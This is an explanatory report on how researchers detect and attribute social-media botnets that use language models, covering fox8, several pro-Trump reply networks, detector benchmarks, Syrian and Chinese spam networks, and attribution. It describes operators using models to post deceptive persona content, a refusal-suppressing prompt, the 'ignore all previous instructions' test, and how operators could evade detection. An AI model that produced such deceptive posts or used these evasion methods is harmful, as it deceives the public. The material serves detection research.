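A language model can write the posts, but the operator still has to register or buy accounts, find profile pictures, choose targets and run everything from a script. Registration dates, reused photographs, follower links, reaction times and shared websites can therefore still reveal a network.

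Researchers can now also look for refusals posted by mistake. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and early versions of ChatGPT usually did so in a standard phrase. A script that posts whatever the model returns will post the refusal too. A refusal in a post is good evidence that a model wrote the post, although people also quote refusals because they find them funny.

### fox8

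Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, describe a botnet they found through posts containing the phrase "as an ai language model". They searched Twitter's archive for the phrase in posts from 1 October 2022 to 23 April 2023, and credit two Twitter users with the idea. The search returned 12,226 posts by 9,112 accounts.

Most of the accounts were probably not bots. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and judged that 76 were likely people posting or reposting ChatGPT's output. The other 24 were likely bots. The same share of the full set would be about 2,200 bots, but because the sample was small, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,500 to 3,000.

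During the check, the researchers noticed that some of the likely bots kept linking to fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. The first site had no connection with the real news outlet at fox8.com. Among the accounts that had posted the phrase, 1,140 linked to at least one of the three sites, and the researchers named this group the fox8 botnet. Thousands of people had posted the phrase, and an ordinary reader could have linked to one of the sites, but few independent users would have done both.

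Most of these accounts were over seven years old, so their registration dates would not have exposed them. Given their age, the operator may have bought or hijacked them. They had profile descriptions, an average of 74 followers, and selfies stolen from Instagram and other sites.

The connections between the accounts were much less ordinary. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the group and was followed by about 14. These numbers varied little between accounts, whereas real follower counts are very uneven, with a few people having many followers and many having few. A program that gave every account a similar quota would produce the pattern in fox8.

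The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the other 7,972 accounts from the search. But most of the fox8 accounts promoted cryptocurrency, so a group of real cryptocurrency enthusiasts would have been a fairer comparison. Such enthusiasts probably talk to one another more than people who merely mentioned ChatGPT.

The accounts divided their activity in similar ways. On average, 26% of their posts were original, 36% were replies and 38% were reposts or quotations, while the human accounts used for comparison varied much more. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program chose each account's next action at random, using the same odds for every account.

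### Why the websites did not lead to a name

Two of the three domains were registered on 8 February 2023 and the third a day later. The sites appeared to use the same template and shared an IP address. They took all their articles from established outlets such as Vox and Forbes, gave no details of editorial staff and showed pop-ups that urged visitors to install suspicious software. The registration dates, the template and the shared IP address together make a single owner likely. The IP address alone would be weak evidence, because hosting companies put many unrelated sites on one server.

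The owner's name was hidden in the registration records, and the internet address identified only a server. A hosting company or registrar might have known who the customer was, but researchers cannot compel it to say.

Even the name of the three sites' owner might not have identified the botnet's operator, because the owner could have been one of several customers. Only about 3% of the bots' posts linked to the sites, and the bots also promoted other cryptocurrency accounts.

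### What the self-revealing posts contained

Yang and Menczer collected up to 200 recent posts from each account and found 1,205 that were self-revealing, or about one per account. They sorted them by what the model had apparently been asked to do:

| Apparent cause | Posts |
|---|---|
| A request for harmful, hateful or negative content | 980 |
| A task beyond the model's abilities, such as browsing Twitter | 148 |
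| Another forbidden request, such as investment advice | 49 |
| None; the model mentioned itself in a positive post | 23 |
| Other | 5 |

Some of the posts named OpenAI, so the researchers concluded that the botnet used ChatGPT. The model's refusals to browse Twitter often appeared in replies, which suggests that the operator was using it to hold conversations.

Harmful requests are heavily over-represented among the refusals, because a model usually carries out a harmless request and leaves no trace. The table therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of the botnet's prompts asked for harmful content. The posts also don't show how much of the botnet's other text came from a model.

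### Detectors tested on fox8

With a score threshold of 2.5 out of 5, Botometer detected almost none of the bots. Its developers had trained the version used before ChatGPT existed, and each account looked normal on its own.

Yang and Menczer also tried two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. GPTZero gave scores near zero to everything, including refusals that had certainly come from a model. OpenAI's classifier gave high scores to the refusals, but its scores for the bots' other posts ranged from 0 to 100.

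Averaging the OpenAI scores for each account worked better. The fox8 accounts averaged 57.7 and an equal number of human accounts averaged 48.6. The researchers chose the threshold between them that gave the highest F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84. This score is less impressive than it looks, because on a set with equal numbers of bots and humans, a program that flags every account as a bot has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

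The bots' average scores varied much less than the humans', with a standard deviation of 2.6 compared with 9.7. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the threshold catches about 97% of the bots but also wrongly flags about a third of the humans. These rates give an F1 of 0.84, the same as the measured value.

The researchers then applied the threshold to 1,986 random accounts that had posted in May 2023, and it flagged 815 (41%). They examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted one or two very short messages in English, which the classifier handled badly, scoring both "thank you" and "amen" over 60.

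Yang and Menczer say that even experts could not easily identify individual fox8 bots, so the hand check can't prove that the other accounts were human. But the classifier's false-positive rate alone would explain most of the 815. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier as unreliable.

### The 686 accounts in American political threads

Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, described a network of at least 686 accounts on X that shared few of fox8's behaviors. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024, always in reply to someone outside the network. Most of the political replies supported Donald Trump and other Republicans or attacked Democrats. Many other replies were about sport, probably as camouflage.

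The two Clemson University researchers do not explain how they found the first accounts or what rule they used to add others, so it is hard to judge how many of the 686 might be real users. They report that the accounts had European-sounding first and last names, and that their pictures often showed cartoons, soldiers, Christian symbols or Trump. The accounts averaged 24 followers, most of them apparently fake.

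The clearest evidence of automation came from posts that accidentally revealed the use of a language model. In May 2024, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. From June, such posts named a different model, Dolphin, whose developer had tuned it to refuse fewer requests.

This should have reduced the kind of mistake that exposed fox8, but Dolphin often added notes on how it had followed its instructions, and the script posted those too. Such notes reveal more about what an operator wants than a refusal does. One said that a post about immigration did not mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions", and another said that a post about baseball did not mention gambling or exceed the character limit.

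A few posts referred to saving kittens. Eric Hartford, Dolphin's creator, had published a prompt that promised the model a $2,000 tip whenever it obeyed and threatened to kill a kitten whenever it refused. The operator had evidently copied this prompt. Because the prompt was on a public blog, its use identifies the software but not the operator.

Linvill and Warren inferred who ran the network mainly from its targets. It took sides in Republican primaries for a Senate seat in Ohio and a House seat in Arizona, and it supported North Carolina's voter identification law. They thought this mixture of candidates and issues did not suggest a foreign government, and considered a domestic campaign possible and perhaps likely. The argument is reasonable, but it does less to rule out a foreign business that takes orders from American customers.

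They also thought a lone enthusiast was very unlikely to be responsible, given the number of accounts, the care taken over their design and the technical skill involved. This is more doubtful, because a script that runs ten accounts can run 686. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports that the researcher Elise Thomas examined another pro-Trump network, which had posted its model's refusals, and thought it could easily be one person's work. It remained unknown who ran the 686 accounts, who paid for them and whether any candidate knew about them.

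DW also describes how some users tested suspected bots by replying "ignore all previous instructions" and adding a new request, hoping that the model would obey. This would have failed with the 686 accounts, because they never answered replies. The test can also produce a false positive, since a person may play along as a joke.

### The pro-Trump reply network of 2025

Another network began posting shortly before the November 2024 election and continued long after it. In *PromptPasta* (2025), Alethea, a company that sells monitoring of such campaigns, identified at least 400 accounts that praised members of the second Trump administration. Alethea adapted the name from "copypasta", internet slang for a passage that people copy and paste, because the accounts share a prompt instead of a passage. For example, their replies about the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, were worded differently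 but often called her both "honest" and "transparent".

Alethea's software could easily match identical posts but had more trouble with these variations. The accounts had other things in common:

- Most were created in batches on the same dates, when no major event would have brought a wave of new users.
- They used stolen or stock pictures, and in a few cases several accounts had the same one.
- They posted only replies, often between five and 15 minutes after the original post and sometimes within a minute.
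- They were active mainly from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time and posted very little at weekends.

Posting during American working hours doesn't necessarily mean that a network's operator is in the United States. A network that replies to news posts within minutes will be busiest when news organisations are, whoever runs it. This explains the quiet weekends less well, because politicians and the media also post on Saturdays. The quiet weekends suggest that somebody switched the program on for the working week or scheduled it to run then, but a person in any country could have chosen an American timetable.

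Over three months, the network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account, so a detector that looks for heavy posting would have found nothing unusual.

Accounts in the network also contradicted each other. After the Justice Department said in July 2025 that it would not release a client list of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts in a cluster of about 140 defended the decision and others attacked Trump over it. Real Trump supporters were also divided, so the split is weak evidence of automation, but it does suggest that nobody was enforcing a script. Alethea thinks the model was repeating opinions from the news and other people's posts.

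At least one account published what looked like a model's error message. Alethea tried several models and got the same words from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is fairly good evidence that the operator used Gemini for at least some posts. Alethea also asked Gemini where the message came from, and it named Google's models, but that answer adds little evidence because language models can't reliably recognise their own output.

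X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation. In a follow-up, Alethea's *Pharma bot network* (2025) described at least 75 more, which replied to news about drug companies. Some were unusually old and may have been bought or stolen, and the operators changed usernames while Alethea was watching. Alethea estimated that the whole network had possibly more than 1,000 active accounts, with at least 10,000 in reserve.

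The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports that the research collective antibot4navalny found more than 1,360 accounts. A quarter of the accounts' posts appeared at over 200 words per minute, which is faster than anyone types, although a person could have pasted the text.

The Insider credits Clemson and Alethea with detecting this network first. Like the 686 accounts that Clemson reported on 30 September 2024, its accounts worked through replies and supported Frank LaRose, Ohio's secretary of state. But about 80% of its 1,360 accounts were created in September and October 2024, so most of them were probably not among the 686. The same operator may have made a new batch, or somebody else may have used the same method.

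Alethea's report did not link the network to a specific actor or to foreign influence. Alethea later publicised press coverage in which, it said, experts had described the network as disinformation "emerging from state actors". The original study does not support that description.

Posting about American subjects is also weak evidence that an account's operator is American. After X introduced its location labels, The Insider reported on pro-Trump accounts that appeared to be run from Southeast Asia. In one group, seven accounts posed as French men aged 40 or 41 who had moved to the United States, and X labeled all seven as located in Thailand. Some accounts in these networks had also posted leftover fragments of a language model's replies to its operator.

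### How well detectors work now

By 2026 text detectors had improved, but mainly when they were given many posts by the same account. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on posts that language models had written to imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. The researchers gave the models a description of each user and, in half the cases, some of the user's earlier posts.

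On new posts made in the same way, their best detector had an AUC of 0.97 (guessing gives 0.5). On single posts from fox8, which it had not seen in training, the best result was 0.72. But when the researchers averaged the scores for all of an account's posts, one detector reached 0.989, and with 20 posts per account it reached about 0.97. Averaging largely cancels out the random variation between posts, so a small difference in style that is hard to detect in one post becomes clear over many.

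Operators can make detection harder. In the study, text was harder to detect if it came from the larger of the two models or from a model that had seen examples of the user's writing. Trokhymovych and colleagues also warn that fox8 is an easy test, because its text comes from an early model and its accounts had all revealed themselves.

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the fox8 accounts are easy to classify. It correctly classified 98.5% of them by combining profiles, sequences of actions and scores from text detectors. Accuracy was the same with profiles alone and 82% with only the text-detector scores. The bots' profiles often mentioned cryptocurrency, and the humans came from datasets collected years earlier, so a classifier could separate the two groups without learning anything about generated text. The "earthquake" shortcut in older datasets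 worked in a similar way.

To get harder examples with reliable labels, some researchers make their own bots. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a simulation from the posts of 1,907 real Reddit users and added 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. These bots were assigned to spread disinformation about wars and American politics. They chose which posts to read and answer, and imitated the posting habits of real users. One detector that used only text classified 51% of the accounts correctly, which is worse than labelling every account human. The best detector, which used the network of replies, classified 90% correctly.

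The 90% figure is partly due to a flaw in the simulation. The real users had written their posts beforehand, so none of them replied to a bot, and a detector could learn that accounts without human replies were bots. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, performance initially fell.

Comparing accounts with one another is still useful, but its success varies greatly between networks. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that tracks changes in an account's habits. Like digital DNA, the method records each action and type of content as a letter. It splits the record into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour, then measures how much each session differs from the one before. The fox8 accounts changed the kind of content they posted more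 than humans did.

The researchers compared this method with three others, on fox8 and on 32 influence campaigns that Twitter had identified:

| What the method uses | F1 on fox8 | Average F1 on the 32 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reposts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Synchronised activity | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Changes in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |

No single trace was reliable in every case. Shared reposts and timing identified almost all of the bots in the fox8 botnet, even though a language model had written their text. The hashtag method produced no false positives there but found only 21% of the bots.

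The new method did best across the campaigns, but the test gave it a considerable advantage. Ariyarathne and colleagues held back one account at a time and trained the classifier on all the others, including the rest of the same campaign. The results therefore measure how well it finds the remaining members of a network that researchers already know, which is easier than discovering a new one.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested whether detectors could find campaigns written by a language model and planted among real messages from 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging service. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once the campaign reworded its messages, left out the links or spread the messages out in time. A program that compared the meaning of messages, even across languages, found the loud campaigns but missed the quiet ones.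 It also produced more false positives for some political viewpoints than for others. This is a serious problem for any method that matches meaning, because people who agree with one another also say similar things.

### The careless operators

The known networks are not a fair sample of those that exist. The 9,112 accounts that Yang and Menczer's search found consist of the 1,140 fox8 accounts and the 7,972 used for comparison, so every fox8 account had posted the phrase they searched for. An account run by the same operator would not be in the dataset if it had never posted the phrase, even if it linked to the same websites.

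A simple filter would have hidden most of these accounts. If a model refuses one request in 100 and the script posts every refusal, an account with 100 posts has a 63% chance of having posted at least one refusal. A filter that blocks 99% of refusals would cut that chance to 1%. In a network of 1,000 such accounts, about ten would still post a refusal, and they would be easy to mistake for people quoting a chatbot.

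Operators can also use models that rarely refuse requests. The operator of the 686 accounts did so, but still leaked other text. Stray model output also helped researchers examine Green Cicada, a network they have linked to China. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg". This is plausible, but researchers who find botnets through such mistakes cannot tell how many operators avoid them.

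Alethea's network shows that researchers don't always need leaked text, since most of its accounts had matching registration dates. But both clues depend on the operator being careless. A more careful operator could buy old accounts, give each one its own picture and have them post at different hours. If researchers have never caught such a network, they have no real examples to train or test a detector on.

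## What a botnet was for and whether anyone saw it

Researchers may know that one operator ran a set of accounts without knowing what the operator wanted or whether the operation succeeded. The accounts' purpose is what the operator meant them to achieve, their reach is the number of real people who saw their posts, and their influence is how those posts changed what people thought or did.

Researchers infer a botnet's purpose from what the accounts posted, where their links led and when they were active. Measuring reach requires a count of people outside the network who saw the posts, but independent researchers have mostly had to rely on likes, replies and reposts, which bots can also produce. Establishing influence requires knowing what people thought beforehand and comparing those who saw the posts with similar people who didn't, which botnet studies rarely do.

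### What operators want

Much of the known activity served one of four purposes:

- Spam tries to make a reader click a link or pay for something, as the Bursty bots did.
- Inflated popularity is a higher number of followers, likes or reposts, usually for a customer.
- Amplification carries a particular message to more people, as the bots in Rome tried to do for their candidate.
- Flooding fills a hashtag or a page of search results with so much other material that people can't find what they are looking for.

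These purposes require different measures of success. A political message that nobody likes or reposts has probably failed. A flood of posts may succeed without any likes, because it only has to make other posts harder to find. Sold followers are effective as soon as they raise the customer's follower count, even if nobody reads their posts.

A botnet's effect doesn't prove its purpose, either. Casino advertisements can bury news of a protest even if the advertiser has never heard of the protest.

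### The Syrian botnet

Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016), in *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, describe a network that posted in Arabic about Syria for 35 weeks in 2012. In April 2012 they began collecting posts that named Syria or one of five Syrian cities. When they mapped who reposted whom around particular events in the civil war, they noticed the same clusters of accounts reposting one another each time.

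The researchers examined 20 of the busiest accounts and found that Twitter had suspended 17 of them at the same moment, around 6:30 a.m. UTC on 20 November. All 17 had been reposting one account, which the paper calls @GB1 to conceal its real name. The researchers traced the reposts backwards and reached 130 accounts.

Fifteen of the 130 accounts may have belonged to real people who had reposted the bots without knowing they were bots. These accounts typically posted 11 times a week and kept posting through week 20, when all the others stopped. That shared pause is better evidence of a single controller than the reposting is, because supporters of one side in a war also repost one another.

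The botnet grew slowly, from two active core bots in the first week to 64 by week 28. Many early accounts lasted only a couple of weeks, and the researchers think the operator was experimenting. @GB1, which wrote posts for the others to repost, appeared in week 14. Later accounts survived much longer. A typical core bot posted about 1,640 times a week, or once every six minutes day and night. At the peak, the rate was once every 1.8 minutes, and Twitter took another five weeks to suspend the network.

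To find out what the botnet was for, the researchers sorted about 1,000 of its original posts by subject, along with similar samples from other people who posted about Syria:

| Category | Botnet | Other Arabic posts | English posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of the war | 52.6% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
| Opinion | 12.4% | 45.3% | 25.8% |
| Not clearly about the war | 31.8% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Spam or phishing | 1.3% | 1.0% | 24.9% |

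The posts in the third row are the basis for reading the botnet as a distraction. Some attached #Syria to foreign news, such as Hurricane Sandy or the sexual abuse scandal at the BBC. Abokhodair and colleagues call this misdirection. Others reported harmless Syrian news, such as a plan to produce 25 short films. They call this smoke screening. Anyone who searched for #Syria to learn about the war would have had to scroll past both kinds of post.

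The pattern fits flooding, but a simpler design could also produce it. Many of the bots' news posts linked to three websites connected to the Syrian state news agency. A script that copied every headline from pro-government sites and added #Syria would post about films and hurricanes too, because such sites cover them. Comparing the bots' posts with everything the sites published would help distinguish the two explanations. An increase in irrelevant news posts on the days of massacres would support the idea of deliberate distraction.

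The categories are also somewhat uncertain. Agreement between two coders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.64 overall but only 0.49 for posts not clearly about the war. The researchers could test only English posts because they had difficulty finding a second fluent Arabic speaker. Still, the gap between 31.8% and 2.8% is too large for coding errors to explain easily.

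The evidence of reach is weaker. The researchers listed the 100 most reposted posts of each week, and 181 of the botnet's posts made the lists. Accounts that probably belonged to real people had reposted only 15 of these. One post reached fourth place with 1,041 reposts, all from the botnet. Since the network had only 130 accounts, each must have reposted it about eight times on average, or more if some took no part.

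The bots seldom posted opinions, but their most popular post among real people was an opinion about a political cartoon, which 237 people reposted. Abokhodair and colleagues take the 15 posts as confirmation that the botnet attracted ordinary users' attention. It did, but the other 166 of the 181 posts appeared popular only because of the botnet's own activity.

### The flood of Chinese city names

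Ten years later, a much larger case raised the same doubt about intent. On 24 November 2022, a fire killed several residents of an apartment building in Urumqi, and protests against COVID-19 restrictions spread across China. People who searched Twitter for the Chinese names of the cities found mostly escort advertisements, pornography and gibberish. Fung reported in *Twitter searches for China protests bombarded by spam and porn* that some researchers thought this looked at first glance like a deliberate attempt by the Chinese government or its allies to hide the protests.

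In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, David Thiel argues that much of the apparent surge was an illusion. Twitter took several days to remove spam, so any search found more of it from the past two days than from the week before. Thiel searched for 39 city names on 29 November and found a steep rise on the 27th and 28th. But a search going back to 15 November showed that similar spam had been common before the fire. A search on 4 December again showed a surge in the latest two days, although the protests had largely ended. When Thiel repeated the original search on 8 December, the peak on 28 November had shrunk by almost half.

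This is good evidence that the spam did not begin with the protests. Thiel also argues that a censor would have targeted protest slogans instead of whole cities. That argument is less convincing, because someone who hears about a protest in Shanghai is likely to search for "Shanghai".

Other evidence suggests the spam was commercial. A New York Times reporter's post on alive.bar summarises an investigation that linked much of it to commercial bot networks. The bots used the names of cities with and without protests, as well as foreign cities. According to Michigan Public (2022), a Semafor reporter contacted one of the advertised escort accounts and was asked where in Beijing the client was. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) followed similar advertisements to gambling sites that seemed to work. Sports betting partly explains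 the foreign place names, since the bots used those of cities and countries with popular teams.

The accusation against the government returned in 2026, when Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote that China floods the site's search results "with porn whenever there is political unrest", as quoted in Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out unrest*. He put the pool at five to ten million accounts. X may have had internal evidence, but The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* points out that the company released none and didn't explain the figure. The spam in 2022 did make news of the protests hard to find, whoever was responsible for it.

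### Chinese-language accounts in the Japanese stream

The best way to avoid Thiel's problem is to collect posts over a long period as they appear, before the platform removes any. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, published in October 2026, comes close, using a full archive of the posts that X's software labelled as Japanese from May 2024 to March 2026. Many of these posts were in Chinese. Japanese mixes Chinese characters with its own phonetic characters, called kana, so the researchers could pick out 1,065,150 accounts that used few or no kana.

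They then removed emoji, links, usernames and spaces, which spammers vary to make copies look different, and looked for repeated text. The most common message, roughly "an opportunity to make money", appeared in 65.6 million posts, of which only 2,327 matched exactly before the cleaning. A text counted as coordinated if several accounts had posted it and at least one of them had done so repeatedly, with a cutoff of three for both. An account counted as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

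This gave 734,173 accounts, or 69% of the Chinese-language group, and about 495 million coordinated posts. Using a cutoff of 30% or 70% instead of half changed the share by only about three percentage points. But accounts could meet the definition without having a common controller, and some of the texts were ordinary phrases such as "five-star review". In a single month, 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts also met the definition, compared with 63.0% of Chinese-language ones.

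The accounts' histories make the case for automation much stronger. Their median active period was about 1.8 days, compared with ten months for other Chinese-language accounts. The median gap between their registrations was 8.9 seconds, but it would have been nearly a minute if the same number of accounts had registered independently over the 23 months. Among accounts that had mentioned others at least 1,000 times, the typical coordinated account had mentioned nine different users, compared with 428 for other Chinese-language accounts.

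By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.79% of the coordinated accounts and 22.0% of a sample of the others. The comparison group makes this stronger than most evidence from suspensions. But X may also look for repeated text, as the researchers did, which would partly explain why the two methods agree.

The researchers had a language model sort the 5,000 most common wordings, which made up 98% of the posts, and a sample of the rest. About 30% of the posts contained no recognisable message, 24% concerned everyday topics such as food and weather, 23% offered ways to make money and 18% consisted of praise or good wishes. Political claims made up 0.038%, or about 188,000 posts.

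Flooding works best with irrelevant material, so posts with little political content could still be part of it. The study therefore tested for flooding separately, on a surge that began on 13 November 2024, shortly after two events. On 8 November X started basing its payments to users for popular posts on likes, replies and other engagement from its paying subscribers. On 11 November a driver killed 35 people in the city of Zhuhai, and the Chinese authorities reportedly restricted discussion of the attack.

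If the accounts were flooding searches about the attack, their posts should have contained words that people would search for. The researchers fixed two lists of such words before they counted:

| Share of text posts containing | Coordinated accounts | Other Chinese-language accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Words about the attack | 0.001% | 0.316% |
| Those words, the city's name or its airshow | 0.074% | 0.475% |
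| Words about X's payments | 2.379% | 0.330% |

Only three of the coordinated accounts' 207,534 text posts used a word from the narrow list, which is strong evidence against a flood aimed at the attack. The evidence that the payments caused the surge is weaker. X paid only for engagement from subscribers, so throwaway accounts could not have earned anyone money by liking and answering posts unless somebody paid for their subscriptions. Other Chinese-language accounts also became about seven times as active on the same day, while the rest of the stream hardly changed. X's software may have started to label more Chinese posts as Japanese, and the researchers call their findings on the surge tentative.

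The second surge began on 25 May 2025, when the coordinated accounts' daily posts rose from 85,000 to 953,000, and they kept rising until July. A labelling change is less likely to explain this surge, because other accounts' activity stayed near its usual level. Much of the increase came from variations on the money-making message. The researchers found no political event or change at X that would explain it.

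Their categories are less reliable than the precise percentages suggest. The kappa for agreement between two human coders was 0.54, and between the humans and the model 0.42. The coders agreed with each other on 45 of the texts that the model had labelled illegal material, but confirmed that label for only 14 of them. Using the human labels would barely change the political share, lowering it to 0.035%.

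The study found that crude Chinese-language spam in this stream was overwhelmingly commercial, but this doesn't rule out a careful political campaign elsewhere on X. The study excluded campaigns written mainly in Japanese, including those others had reported around Japanese politics, and it couldn't detect accounts that used a language model to reword each post.

The researchers examined 116,532 coordinated posts with at least 1,000 reactions each. Most of the reactions came from other coordinated accounts. Only 0.75% of the posts set off a chain of replies and reposts at least five levels deep, compared with 19.5% of popular posts by other Chinese-language accounts. The main exception was posts with adult sexual terms, where between 36% and 41% of reactions came from outside the Chinese-language group. Ordinary users accounted for at most that share, because the outsiders could include spam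 accounts with too few posts to qualify for the group.

### When the same account reposts again

Repost counts can mislead even more than the Syrian case suggests. A user can undo a repost and then repost again, which puts the same post back in front of followers. Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Attentional DoS*, looked for these repeats in 4.43 billion reposts from the Japanese stream. One account had reposted a single post thousands of times. In 7,723 cases, repeats made up over 90% of a post's reposts, and typically only one account had reacted to the post at all.

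The researchers compared posts that received early repeats with similar posts that an account of comparable reach had reposted only once. They estimated an account's reach from how many people usually reacted after it reposted something. The final number of people who reacted was almost the same in both groups, except for a small gain when the repeats came within the first hour. The repeats raised the number of reposts but seem to have brought few new people. The study can't prove this, because accounts choose which posts to repeat and might pick ones that were already failing, which would hide a real benefit.

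Repeatedly reposting the same post is also not a reliable sign of a botnet. A Japanese convenience-store chain held a giveaway that people could enter every day by reposting, and 18,874 accounts did so repeatedly. Toya and colleagues separated such cases from spam by checking whether the accounts also habitually did this with many other posts. When several habitual accounts repeatedly reposted the same post, 98% of their repeats were of text written only in Chinese characters, most of it apparently commercial spam.

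### Six networks and the 2022 midterms

Political networks can be just as ineffective. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had commented on the coming US midterm elections. Twitter's technical data suggested that three were linked to China and three to Iran. Most were small sets of fake American personas, which people may have run by hand.

In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues found that 84% of the posts they counted (592,333 of 705,864) had no likes. The most successful post received 31,303 likes, replies and other reactions. They concluded that the networks had not drawn significant engagement, and that real Americans dominated the conversations the accounts had tried to join.

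The 84% figure probably overstates the failure, because the total includes reposts of other people's messages and Twitter credits likes on a repost to the original. One account made more than 300 reposts a day, all of which would normally count as posts without likes.

Engagement also varied widely between networks. One network of 16 accounts, with technical links to Iran, received 1.36 million likes for 24,579 posts, an average of 55 each. It had joined a community of Trump's opponents who followed one another back and shared each other's posts. Another network, of 22 accounts in a right-wing community, posted ten times as much but averaged about two likes per post. A network of three accounts posing as Floridians never got more than 78 reactions to a post.

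Counting likes can miss some of an account's reach. An account called 10Votes81 posed as a progressive campaign group and had only 2,244 followers, but several politicians thanked it for its support, a candidate for county commissioner in Texas posted its endorsement on Facebook, and a Washington television station quoted one of its posts. The account's figures would not include people who saw the endorsement on the candidate's page.

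### From reach to persuasion

None of these figures measures persuasion. Someone may be persuaded by a post without interacting with it, and most people who like a post about Trump's faults probably disliked him already. DiResta wrote that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact" in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, when discussing a network that X had disclosed in August 2026.

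Simulations can estimate potential spread but have the same limit. Di Marco and colleagues used repost networks from campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states. They simulated messages that started with a campaign's accounts and had a fixed probability of passing along each link, then compared them with messages that started from the same number of accounts chosen at random or from the network's densely connected core. Messages from several campaigns spread at least as widely as those from the core. In a separate analysis of actual reposts during the 2019 British election, coordinated accounts had little influence on how posts spread.

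The favourable results may partly reflect how the networks were built. In the Spanish network, 140 of the 275 accounts belonged to the campaign itself, so a message could spread widely without reaching many outsiders. The simulation also treats all accounts as equally likely to pass a message on, and it doesn't measure whether anyone believed the message.

Some studies have directly tested whether the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran accounts posing as Americans, persuaded Twitter users. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) cites a survey of 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users that found no evidence that the company's accounts had changed their opinions or voting decisions. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*.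 According to *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023), they found that a small group of users, who identified as Republicans, received most of the exposure. They found no significant relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

These results are evidence against large effects, but a survey of this size could miss a small one. The 2020 study found significant differences in users' behaviour before and after the company's accounts contacted them. But it had no comparable group of users who weren't contacted, so the differences could come from the election, which gave users more to post about.

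## From network to operator: the evidence for attribution

Researchers could test whether the Internet Research Agency changed anyone's opinions because they knew which accounts it had run. They seldom know who ran a network's accounts. Ferrara (2019) writes in *Bots, elections, and social media* that attribution has proved challenging in most cases of political manipulation by bots. Ferrara treats the Russian campaign of 2016 as an exception and credits a Senate committee's investigation for the attribution.

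### Four levels of attribution

An attribution can make any of four claims:

1. One controller runs the accounts.
2. The controller is in a particular place.
3. The controller is a particular person, firm or agency.
4. A particular sponsor ordered or paid for the activity.

Echeverria and Zhou made only the first claim about the Star Wars botnet. In its report on SIREN, a Twitter botnet that advertised pornographic websites, the security company ZeroFox also wrote that the people running the botnet "appear to be from Eastern Europe". In the Rome case, researchers knew that a marketing firm had run the accounts and that a candidate for mayor had hired the firm.

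Evidence for one of these claims need not support the next. Two rectangles on a map can show that one program made 350,000 accounts without indicating the programmer's country. A login from St Petersburg doesn't show who pays the person who logged in. The claims can also be settled out of order. Someone who buys 1,000 followers knows who the sponsor is, but may not know who the seller is or where the seller is based.

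Vague wording often makes it unclear what an attribution claims. When members of the US Congress released data on Russian activity in the 2016 election, Representative Adam Schiff's summary listed more than 36,000 "Russian-linked bot accounts" and 3,841 accounts affiliated with the Internet Research Agency. "Russian-linked" could refer to a place, an operator, a sponsor or an opinion. *Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US* (2018) reports that inquiries to Schiff's office and Twitter did not resolve how the two groups differed.

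The same vagueness affected news reports. In November 2017 Newsweek reported that "Russian bots" were promoting #BoycottKeurig, a call to boycott a maker of coffee machines. Its source was Hamilton68, a website that tracked the hashtags used by 600 accounts "linked to Russian influence efforts online". DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2017) points out that these accounts ranged from outlets run by the Kremlin to people who repeated its themes without necessarily realising it. A hashtag could therefore appear on the site without any bots or Russians being involved, because some Americans who had shared such material before were using it.

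### Evidence that fits two explanations

If a network of accounts praises the Chinese government and posts almost entirely between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Beijing time, its operator could be a state unit or a company in China that sells posts to anyone who pays. Both keep office hours, so the posting times don't show which one runs the network.

The odds formula from the Star Wars classifier shows why this matters. To compare two explanations, a researcher multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely each makes the evidence:

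odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if a state unit runs the accounts) ÷ (chance of the evidence if a commercial seller does)

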